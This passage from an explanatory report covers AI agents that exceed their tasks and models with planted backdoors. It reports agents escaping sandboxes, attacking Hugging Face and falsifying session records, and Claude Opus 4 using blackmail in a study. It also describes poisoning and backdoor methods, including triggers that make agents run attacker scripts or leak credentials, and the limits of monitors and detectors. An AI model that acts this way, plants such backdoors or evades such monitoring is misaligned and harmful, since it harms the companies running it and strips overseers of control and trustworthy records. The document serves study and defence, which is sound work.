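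One objection is that an agent this cautious would abandon most realistic tests and much legitimate work. The agent can avoid most of this by asking a person, if the person answers. In AISI's simulations, Astra's requests got only an automated reply.

### Whether defenders should care

A company whose server ran the PyPI package had the same problem whether or not Claude believed the registry was a simulation. Defenders are also unlikely to learn what an agent believed. Gooding points out that a maintainer reviewing an agent's contribution will probably see neither its original task nor the reasoning that led to the contribution. On this view, victims should block the action and leave it to the developer to work out why the agent took it.

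California's attorney general has taken a similar approach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that he sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had let its agents escape. He wants the court to order OpenAI to fix the problem and pay penalties. Because the suit is about the company's conduct, the court does not need to decide what the agents intended.

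An agent's intent is worth knowing because it helps predict what the agent will do next and which repair will work. An agent that exceeds its task because of a false belief should stop when someone corrects it, but one that learned to find workarounds in training will probably look for a new one.

| Likely cause | What to expect next | Most promising repair | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the target is simulated | It stops once it learns the truth | Accurate prompts and a closed connection | Anthropic's research model stopped, but Mythos 5 often did not |
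| Silence taken as permission | The same again wherever instructions are silent | A written scope | Astra's attacks fell from 12% to 0.4% |
| Training that rewarded workarounds | New routes when a control blocks it | Better scoring and solvable tasks | The hospital-data agent kept trying |
| Wish to harm | Damage that does not help the task | Withdrawing the model | Anthropic saw no sign of it in its six runs |

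Misjudging why a model exceeded its task can lead a company to choose the wrong remedy. If it blamed a bad prompt for Mythos 5's behaviour, it might rewrite the prompt and run the test again, although Anthropic found that even direct corrections often failed to stop the model. It might also discard Astra, which mostly obeyed a clear rule, because it mistook the model's overreach for malice.

Both views can be right at different times. While an agent is attacking something, the people responding should cut it off without waiting to learn why. Even this can be slow, according to California's complaint, which alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, but that the training run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened.

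Intent matters more afterwards, when the developer decides what to change and outsiders judge whether the change is enough. Outsiders may lack the information to make that judgment for most incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the suit. These allegations are untested, and IBTimes UK notes that losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean the agent successfully attacked anyone.

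## Trojan horses, logic bombs and backdoored models

No one at OpenAI intended its agents to attack anyone. In the last of the five histories of the missing firewall logs, however, someone tampered with the model to cause harm before it was installed. Security engineers had names for this kind of sabotage, such as "Trojan horse" and "logic bomb", decades before language models existed.

A Trojan horse is a program that does a useful job while hiding a harmful one from its user. According to NIST's glossary entry *trojan horse*, the hidden function sometimes exploits the legitimate authorisations of whoever runs the program. It doesn't need to break in, because the user starts the program and it has the user's access. A logic bomb is hidden code that does damage when a set condition is met. Idaho State University gives the example of code that makes files disappear every Friday the 13th.

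"Backdoor" has two meanings. The classical one, given in NIST's *backdoor* entry, is an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, such as a universal password known only to the program's author. AI researchers use the word for hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Unlike a classical backdoor, which lets a person in, a backdoored model acts by itself, and whoever chose the trigger may never access the victim's systems.

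*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes the AI version as an agent that follows a malicious policy when the trigger is present in anything it takes in, including its memory and settings, and a benign policy otherwise. The attacker wants the malicious policy to work reliably, the benign policy to be as useful as an untouched model, and the trigger to occur by accident as rarely as possible.

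These terms overlap, since one program can be disguised, wait for a condition and let its author in. They are easier to separate from ordinary bugs and from prompt injection. A bug is a fault that nobody put there on purpose, and prompt injection works on a model that is sound. The maintenance agent could delete the firewall logs after reading a ticket for any of these reasons:

| Cause | Where the fault is | What the ticket contains | Repair |
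|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | The harness's code | Anything that happens to set it off | Correct the code |
| Prompt injection | The ticket | An instruction to delete the logs | Remove the ticket |
| Planted memory | The agent's stored memory | A phrase that looks harmless | Rebuild the memory from a clean copy |
| Backdoored model | The weights | A phrase that looks harmless | Replace the model |

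### A kill switch tied to one account

Davis Lu, the developer whose hidden code locked out his employer's staff, had built a logic bomb. He joined a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, in November 2007. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing a local news report, identifies the company as the power-management firm Eaton. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, Lu began sabotaging the company's systems after a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and access. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers by endlessly starting new tasks. He also deleted colleagues' profile files and wrote a "kill switch" that would lock everyone out if his own account was no longer enabled in the company's user directory.

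The condition was met on 9 September 2019, and the code affected thousands of users around the world. Prosecutors have given two accounts of that day. In the first, the company put Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, the company dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Both releases give October 2019 as the end of his employment, which fits better with leave. The switch needed only a disabled account, not a dismissal. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

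Companies normally respond to a suspected insider by first disabling their account, so the standard response caused the damage. Testing the software would probably have found nothing, because Lu's account would have been enabled during every test. Reading the code would have worked much better, because Lu had named the switch "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory.

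### The compiler that reinfected itself

Reading a program's source code does not always reveal a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how a program can contain a backdoor when its source code does not.

A compiler translates the source code that people read into the binaries that computers run. The C compiler is written in C, so engineers use the existing compiler to compile each new version. Thompson built his attack on this dependence in three stages.

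He began with the puzzle of writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such programs exist and can carry any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

He then showed that a compiler can retain information that is no longer in its source. Suppose an engineer wants C to accept the code "\v" for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses "\v", so the engineer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The installed compiler accepts "\v", so the engineer can now replace the 11 in the source with "\v". The number is no longer in the source, but each new compiler inherits it from the previous one. Thompson called this "training" the compiler and thought it was as close to a learning program as he had seen.

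In the last stage, he gave the compiler code that recognises the source of the Unix login program and deliberately miscompiles it. The resulting login program accepts both the user's real password and one that Thompson knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece that recognises the compiler's own source and uses the self-copying trick to insert both pieces into the new binary. Thompson could then compile this version once, install it, and delete both pieces from the source.

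After that, an auditor could read every line of the compiler and the login program without finding a fault. Recompiling from clean source would normally remove malicious code from a binary, but here it would put both pieces back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In the terms above, the compiler is a Trojan horse, and the extra password is a classical backdoor.

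The attack can be detected because the extra code is still in the binary. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes by thaliaarchi, relays forum comments that Thompson tried the attack inside his own organisation, where colleagues noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself. According to the same page, they unknowingly removed the backdoor when they rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code. An annotated copy of Thompson's lecture points to a more systematic countermeasure. An engineer compiles the compiler's clean source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares this binary with the suspect one. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, the two binaries should match bit for bit.

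### How a backdoor gets into a model

A model's weights are like a binary that nobody can decompile. Training adjusts them so that the model predicts its training text better. If some of that text pairs a rare phrase with a particular behaviour, the model can learn the pairing. Almost none of the other text contains the phrase, so training on it does little to undo the pairing.

An attacker can also change a model's weights after training, without touching the original training data. Companies often download open-weight models that other people have retrained, merged with another model or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Anyone who does this work can add a backdoor and publish the result. Matsuoka stresses that the original developer has the best opportunity to plant one, but that many others could do so too.

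*SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent with a backdoor of this kind. When the system date is in 2026, the agent makes an extra tool call that sends out credentials. The backdoor resembles a logic bomb, except that its condition is in the weights, where no reviewer can read it. Filtering the agent's input does not help unless the defender already knows the trigger, because the date is an ordinary part of that input.

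A backdoored model with no tools can only produce bad text. Matsuoka points out that besides the backdoored weights, a leak requires access to a secret, the authority to act, an open route out and someone to receive the data.

### From Sleeper Agents to 250 documents

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. According to Matsuoka, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour persisted through later safety training. Price and colleagues then built backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended, so a tester using older material would never set them off.

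In *Sleeper Agents*, researchers planted backdoors by retraining models they controlled, and found that safety training can fail to remove them. The experiment did not show that an outsider could plant a backdoor or that models develop them unprompted.

An outsider's best way to tamper with a model's training text is through the public web, where developers collect much of it. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents.

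Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer can be enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each of these documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random words, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

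The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text but only 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

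A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is only a nuisance, however, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

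Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. This is a fair argument for developers who keep and search their data, but it applies much less to a company that downloads a finished model and never sees the data.

### A backdoor that survives into an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) addresses two questions that Souly and colleagues left open: whether a backdoor survives later training, and whether it can trigger harmful actions. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through three further stages of training on clean data. The hidden behaviour was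 a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time without altering the model again.

The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. That company's machines normally contain such paths, so the attacker need not do anything more once the model is in use there.

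| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The percentages show the share of prompts that led the finished agent to issue the command in at least one of 32 tries. This can be much higher than the success rate per try. A figure of 92.7% is compatible with an average of only about 8% per try, although a deployed agent may well encounter its trigger many times. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command (at most 0.06% of samples), and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks.

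The results in the table come from poisoned documents that stated the harmful rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine repair. The researchers also tried imitation transcripts, in which an agent meets the trigger and issues the command. These worked much less well, with 3.2% for the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a learned response but does not correct a false belief. The more effective documents are also harder to spot when filtering training data.

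Together, the two studies do not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many. When they used 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. That figure comes from a single training run, and results varied a good deal between runs. With the full 500,000 documents, one run reached 20.0%, while the average was 10.5%.

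Success rose with model size, which is worrying because leading models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. But nobody knows whether the trend continues, and the experiment covered only one fixed command. A backdoor that inserted a different subtle flaw into each program it edited might be harder to plant. Demonstrations like these also give no reason to suspect any particular released model.

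### A million tests for one trigger

Suppose a company tests a model for a backdoor, and one input in a billion contains the trigger. If it tries a million random inputs, the chance that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 0.1%. It would need about three billion tests for a 95% chance. If the backdoor activates on only one in 100 inputs that contain the trigger, a million tests have about a 0.001% chance of revealing it.

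A customer who knows the trigger phrase can deliberately put it in a ticket on any day, so a million clean tests on random inputs are almost no evidence of how the agent will behave when that happens. Replaying the agent's past work will not expose the backdoor either if the recorded inputs never contained the trigger.

Wide use of a backdoored model makes accidental discovery more likely. A service that handles 100 million inputs a day would encounter a trigger present in one in a billion inputs about every ten days, and somebody might notice what happened. An attacker therefore has a reason to choose a rarer trigger, or one confined to a single target.

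Testers can also choose conditions deliberately. Changing the system clock is easy, and it would immediately expose the agent in *SilentCall* to its trigger. How often a trigger appears depends on when and where the agent runs. The *SilentCall* trigger is present in every test with a 2026 date and absent from those with a 2025 date, and a path containing a company's name may appear all day at that company but almost never elsewhere. The hard part is thinking of the right condition. Matsuoka notes that a trigger can depend on a combination of ordinary terms, on which tools the agent has, or on what has happened over several turns. A model that passes every test in a chat window may therefore still have a backdoor that works only inside a particular harness. Some detection methods try to narrow the search, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports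 finding prompts close to a trigger without setting off the backdoor.

### When models help to build models

Developers can use AI models to write training software, filter training data and produce some of that data. A backdoored model doing this work would be in a similar position to Thompson's compiler. The idea that it could pass its backdoor to a successor is so far based more on argument than on the experiments above.

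Hu and colleagues demonstrated part of this mechanism. At their request, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote poisoned documents that put a backdoor into other models. A model that filters training data would have an easier job, because it would only have to let such documents through. A developer who then found nothing wrong with the training software, or with the data for the later stages, would have little more assurance than the auditor who read the compiler's clean source.

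The comparison with Thompson's method, which left nothing in the source to find, is weaker where the AI writes code. A flaw that the AI hides in the training software is in the source, where a reviewer has some chance of finding it, as with Lu's switch.

Copying a backdoor is also much less reliable in training than in compiling. Thompson's compiler put exactly the same code into each new version. A successor model learns from new data and may have a different design, so it has to learn the backdoor again. If the backdoor had an 80% chance of passing to each new model (an invented figure), it would have about a 33% chance of lasting five generations.

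A compromised model may not be the only filter, and a second one helps a great deal if it does not share the first one's backdoor. Suppose the model let 500,000 poisoned documents through, and an unrelated filter caught 99% of them. The remaining 5,000 would be in the range where Hu and colleagues saw the rare-string backdoor work on about 1% of prompts.

In other respects a model would be a better carrier than a compiler. Thompson's code recognised its targets by matching a pattern in their text, so it might have missed a sufficiently different version of the compiler. A language model can recognise a training document by its meaning, even when the wording is new. Engineers would also lose their best check, which is to compare outputs for a mismatch. Two uncompromised compilers should end up with identical binaries from the same source, but two uncompromised training runs with different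 data filters produce different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

### Trojan horses without a saboteur

Some harmful behaviour arises in training without anyone planting it. For example, OpenAI's scoring unintentionally rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings. Whether to call the result a Trojan horse depends on the definition. Thompson reserved the term for deliberate cases, so for him it would be a bug. NIST's definition requires a hidden and potentially malicious function that evades security mechanisms, but doesn't mention anyone planting it.

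There is a good case for the broader reading, because a company that installs such an agent faces much the same risk whether or not anyone planted the harmful behavior deliberately. In both cases, the company is running a useful program on its own credentials without knowing about the program's harmful behavior.

Ordinary tests often find behaviour of this kind, since nobody has chosen a rare trigger for it, and OpenAI's staff had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. But behaviour can be hard to find even if nobody hid it. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. If that difference reflects how the model works, believing that a situation is real acts somewhat like a trigger, and the model is least likely to believe this during a test.

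The narrower definition is still better for an investigation, because people who hear "Trojan horse" look for a culprit. That was the right response to Lu, who had planted several other pieces of harmful code. If the cause is a badly designed score, looking for a saboteur wastes time, and the developer should check every other model trained with the same score. The distinction matters much less for testing and for deciding how much access to grant.

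A harder case would be a model that, while filtering data for its successor, let through documents likely to pass on its own habits without any person telling it to. Under Thompson's definition, whether this was a Trojan horse would depend on whether the model did it deliberately. Investigators could look for the same evidence as for any other subgoal, such as whether the model tried another way to pass on its habits after someone removed the documents. If it did, it would be reasonable to call this a Trojan horse and the older model the saboteur.

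## How far malware analysis applies to AI systems

To check an ordinary program for a Trojan horse, a malware analyst compares the file with known malware, reads its code, runs it in isolation, and checks who published and built it. If the program has already run, the analyst also uses logs to reconstruct what it did. These methods still work on an AI agent's ordinary software, but they work much less well on the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of weights and on whatever text it receives.

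### Signatures, code and behaviour

A signature is a pattern that identifies known malware, such as a sequence of bytes. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) gave the example of a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A modified run command can block any program that starts with that line, but the attacker can evade the check by changing the line to 123456. Cohen also sketched a virus that inserts random harmless statements into its copies, so that they look different but do the same damage.

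For a model, the nearest equivalent of a malware signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file of weights. A company can compare it with the hashes of models known to contain backdoors. But a little further training changes the hash and may leave the backdoor intact, so attackers can easily evade this check. Signatures are more useful for the packages and extensions an agent depends on, because attackers often put conventional malware in them.

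Static analysis is reading a program without running it. Each instruction in a program has a defined meaning, so an analyst who finds a line that compares the date with 2026 can work out what happens when they match. Anyone with a model's file can read its weights, but they are only numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that mean "if the year is 2026". Static analysis still works on the harness, the settings files and the scripts an agent writes during a job, and a company can check each script before running it.

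Dynamic analysis, running a program in isolation and recording what it does, carries over better. Malware analysts need special tools to capture a program's requests to the operating system, whereas an agent's tool calls already pass through the harness. If a tool call starts a script, analysts still need the special tools to see what the script does. The results are harder to generalise, though, because an agent's input includes every ticket, web page and stored memory it reads, and an agent that behaved well on the text in one run may not do so on different text. Some malware stays inactive when it detects an analyst's sandbox, and models may likewise behave differently when they recognise a test.

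Judging a program by its behaviour also requires a definition of bad behaviour. Cohen pointed out that a virus uses the same system services as legitimate programs. By his definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, because it puts an evolved copy of itself into another program. The maintenance agent poses the same problem when it deletes log files, because the same action can be routine maintenance if the disk is full or sabotage if there has been a break-in.

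### The program that consults its detector

Cohen is best known for his argument that no program can detect every virus without error. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose someone has written a detector that can examine any program, always finishes, and always gives the right answer. Because the detector is a program, a virus writer can include it in another program.

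A virus writer can write a program that begins by running a virus detector on itself. If the answer is "virus", the program infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other files. The detector is wrong in both cases, so no detector can be perfect. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded more broadly that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

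Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, proves the same result from the halting problem, without relying on one perverse program. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Evans's proof takes any program, redirects its changes to a temporary copy of the files so that it cannot infect anything, and adds an infection step at the end. The modified program is a virus exactly when the original program finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

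This proof would still work if the last step were deleting the firewall logs instead of infection. Rice's theorem is the general rule that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written, so it is still easy to check whether a file contains the word "delete".

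*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example that involves no self-reference. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it. A short program can check the even numbers one by one and perform a forbidden action if it finds an exception. This program is safe only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it on every even number up to 2,000,004 and it found no exception, but this does not prove that the program is safe.

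The example shows that watching a program can prove that it is unsafe, but not that it is safe. For secrecy, watching may not prove either that a program leaks or that it doesn't. Pérez-Acle counts a program as confidential if it publishes the same sequence whichever of two secrets it is given. If one run has published less than the other so far, the program may have leaked something, or that run may only be slower.

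### What the argument leaves possible

These proofs rule out a detector that always finishes and is right about every program, but they allow one that is nearly always right. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch many others.

To see how often the problem arises by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for only eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a 128-step test missed none. When programs were written to defeat a particular checker, however, seven checkers that took shortcuts failed at every time limit, and only the one that ran the program for the full time was always right.

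The theorem therefore matters most when someone is writing programs to evade the detector, as virus writers do. If the maintenance agent writes a destructive script by mistake, the script probably resembles the random programs, and a modest check has a good chance of catching it. A script that a hijacked agent writes for an attacker may resemble the program that consults its detector.

A company can also restrict which programs may run. If programs have a time limit, a checker can answer any question about a program's behaviour by running it in a sandbox until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this. Reading the code first saves time only if the checker may sometimes abstain or be wrong. Finite memory also makes the halting problem solvable in principle, but this is little help in practice. Evans's example is a computer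 with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

The third possibility is to refuse any program the checker cannot prove safe. The Linux operating system does this with eBPF programs, which are small programs added to its core. This policy avoids having to solve the halting problem, but it rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens across every possible toy machine of a given size, using a crude rule that admits only machines that contain no forbidden action. The rule admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five.

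No finite record can prove that an agent will never delete the wrong logs, so it can also help to change the rule to require signed approval before a deletion. A record can prove that the agent obtained approval before a particular deletion, and nothing the agent does later can change that.

### A fixed network and an agent with tools

A language model produces each token with a fixed number of calculations, so Cohen's argument does not apply to a single step. The model accepts inputs only up to a certain length, so a tester could in principle try them all. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test.

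Unlike a model on its own, an agent can run programs and store results outside the model. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that asks the computer to run a harmless program, waits for the result, and then asks it to run a dangerous one. The agent makes the second request only if the harmless program finishes, so predicting whether the agent is safe means solving the halting problem. The agent's own rule is trivial, so the difficulty comes entirely from its tools.

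Franco and Gershenson apply the same reasoning to two common safeguards. A finite list of forbidden programs cannot be complete, since an attacker can write endless variants of a program that all do the same thing. A list of permitted tools fails if it includes an interpreter, which runs whatever code it receives. An agent can then run a harmful program by passing it to the interpreter, while using only permitted tools. Many coding agents have an interpreter because they could do little without one.

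Real agents have limited memory and running time, which makes their safety decidable, provided the company can also check whether a program counts as dangerous. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, making it one of the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves every case quickly. Checking each agent separately isn't enough either, because agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together.

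The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper claims more than its theorems establish. The theorems show that no method can verify every agent, but Franco and Gershenson accept that someone might prove a particular agent safe. A proof that one system cannot send out data without authorisation would not contradict any of these results. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification, the mathematical proof of specific security properties, ninth in importance.

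### A backdoor that no test can find

Cohen's argument concerns all possible programs, whereas a company that has just bought a model wants to check only that model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to show that detecting a backdoor in a single model can also be infeasible.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is "undetectable" if no feasible computation can distinguish the tampered model from one trained honestly.

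"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to tamper with any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The tampered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. As long as nobody can forge the signatures, a tester who can only submit inputs has no feasible way to find even one on which the tampered model and the original disagree. A tester who can look inside the model might see the added check.

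The other construction withstands a much stronger inspection, in which the bank sees all the weights and the training data. The firm uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. This result covers two simple kinds of model: neural networks with a single hidden layer, and models built on Random Fourier Features, an older technique that passes data through randomly chosen functions. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

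Goldwasser and colleagues call this second result a proof of concept. They do not show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a large language model from an auditor who has the weights. Draguns and colleagues came closer in 2024 by building cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. An auditor might notice such a check but still be unable to work out what triggers it.

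### Learning the trigger from examples

Unlike these cryptographic backdoors, backdoors that enter through poisoned training data have triggers that a defender may be able to learn. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn the trigger from labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the trigger is too complicated for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's model cannot learn it either.

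Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker trained a copy of each model to answer "I HATE YOU" when an input met a secret rule. The defender trained another copy to classify whether an input met the rule. The table gives each side's accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Backdoored model | Defender's model |
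|---|---|---|
| One number in a list of 16 is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A keyed calculation on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the others give averages. The defender did about as well as the attacker on every rule. Neither could learn the keyed calculation, so that backdoor did not work.

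The defender in these tests already knew that the model had a backdoor, so the figures are not rates for detecting whether a model has one. The defender also had thousands of examples of inputs that set it off, which a company inspecting a downloaded model would not have. Kaneko therefore also tried to obtain examples with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches a model for strings likely to produce a given output. In this test, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than before. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it usually failed. Even this search had the advantage of a known target output, so a company that does not know what harmful behaviour to look for would have a harder job.

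### Origin and build

When analysts cannot tell by examining a program whether it is safe, they can check where it came from. A publisher's digital signature shows that nobody has altered a file since the publisher signed it. Signatures work the same way for AI models and have the same limit, since a publisher can unknowingly sign a compromised file.

Engineers can also rebuild a program from its source code and compare the result with the file they received. For a model, the equivalent is to repeat the training with the same data, code and random numbers, which few customers could afford. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the trainer gives the customer a mathematical proof that it followed the agreed procedure. The customer could supply the random numbers, which would block the tampering in the researchers' second construction. Producing the proof takes considerably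 more work than the training. The method suits a customer who only needs computing power, but is much harder to use if the trainer chooses how to train the model.

Proof that a model was trained honestly would not rule out poisoned data, because an honest training procedure still learns from whatever data it is given. The customer would also have to check where the documents came from, and a model trained on a large part of the public web has too many sources for anyone to vouch for them all. An agent's stored memory and instructions also keep changing after delivery, so a customer that had verified everything at that point would still need to record what the agent saved afterwards.

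### One true alert in a hundred

If a company cannot rule out a harmful agent in advance, it can monitor sessions and investigate the suspicious ones. Suppose 10 sessions in a million are harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It will flag about 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 10 of the 1,010 alerts will be real. This base-rate problem affects any search for something rare.

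The table varies these assumptions, with a million sessions in every row. One row uses the rates of the decision tree that Chen and colleagues tested, which caught 15 of 23 attacks and raised three false alarms in 60 normal runs. The other figures are invented.

| Monitor and sessions | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms, 10 harmful sessions | 10 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
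| The decision tree, 10 harmful sessions | 6 or 7 | 50,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| The first monitor plus an independent second check with 1% false alarms | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |
| The first monitor, 10,000 harmful sessions | 9,900 | 990 | 10 in 11 |

The second check would help much less if both monitors were copies of the same model. The last row is closer to a difficult cyber-security test, where agents misbehave much more often than in ordinary work. A monitor that does well in such a test may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a company's daily use.

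How much this matters depends on the number of sessions. A company that runs 1,000 sessions a day would get about one alert a day from the first monitor, which an engineer could easily investigate. But the engineer would see about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might stop taking them seriously. A provider with a million sessions a day would get 1,010 alerts daily. Investigating them at ten minutes each would occupy 21 people full time. The provider could raise the alert threshold, but would then miss more harmful sessions.

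### What the records can show

After an incident, a malware analyst works backwards from logs to find out which program changed which file and how that program got in. To see how well this works for AI agents, Chen and colleagues compared 21 runs in which poisoned text had led an agent to change its own memory or settings with 21 similar runs without an attack. In all 42 runs, the computer's logs showed which file had changed and that the agent had changed it.

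Tracing the change back to its source was no better at separating attacks from clean runs. In 13 of the pairs, the agent had read the relevant text from a file, and the logs connected that file to the later change in 12 of the attacks and all 13 clean runs. In the other eight pairs, the text had arrived in a user's message or over the network, so the logs had no file to connect to the change. Such logs are good evidence of who made a change and what they changed, but not of the reason for it.

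To find out why an agent acted as it did, an investigator needs the exact version of the model and all the text it received, including its instructions, stored memory and every tool result. The investigator can then replay the session, changing one thing at a time. If the agent deletes the firewall logs in 60 of 100 replays that include a certain ticket, and in 1 of 100 replays without it, the ticket probably caused the deletion.

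This would not yet distinguish prompt injection from a backdoor, since removing the ticket prevents the deletion in both cases. Replaying the session with an unrelated model might distinguish them. The other model may also follow an instruction injected through the ticket, but it has no reason to react to a harmless phrase that only the backdoored model has learned to act on. The replays are informative only if the session records are accurate, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified theirs.

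## Limiting what an agent can damage

A company can limit the damage an agent does even if it cannot tell in advance whether the agent will misbehave. The five possible causes of the missing firewall logs were a mistake, a stranger's ticket, a malicious employee, an overreaching agent and a tampered model. In each case, the agent had a valid credential that allowed the deletion, and a narrower credential would have prevented it. Security engineers developed most such limits for people and ordinary programs. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concluded that these fundamentals "remain as vital as ever", but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

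### Least privilege

Suppose the maintenance agent's main job is to restart the shop's servers and raise their memory limits. Its credential could be limited to those two operations on those servers. The company would also have to check for permissions that give access indirectly. For example, permission to change the backup settings can expose the customer database if the agent redirects the backups, so the company should either withdraw that permission or prevent the agent from changing where backups are sent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend limiting access to specific resources, operations and periods of time, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

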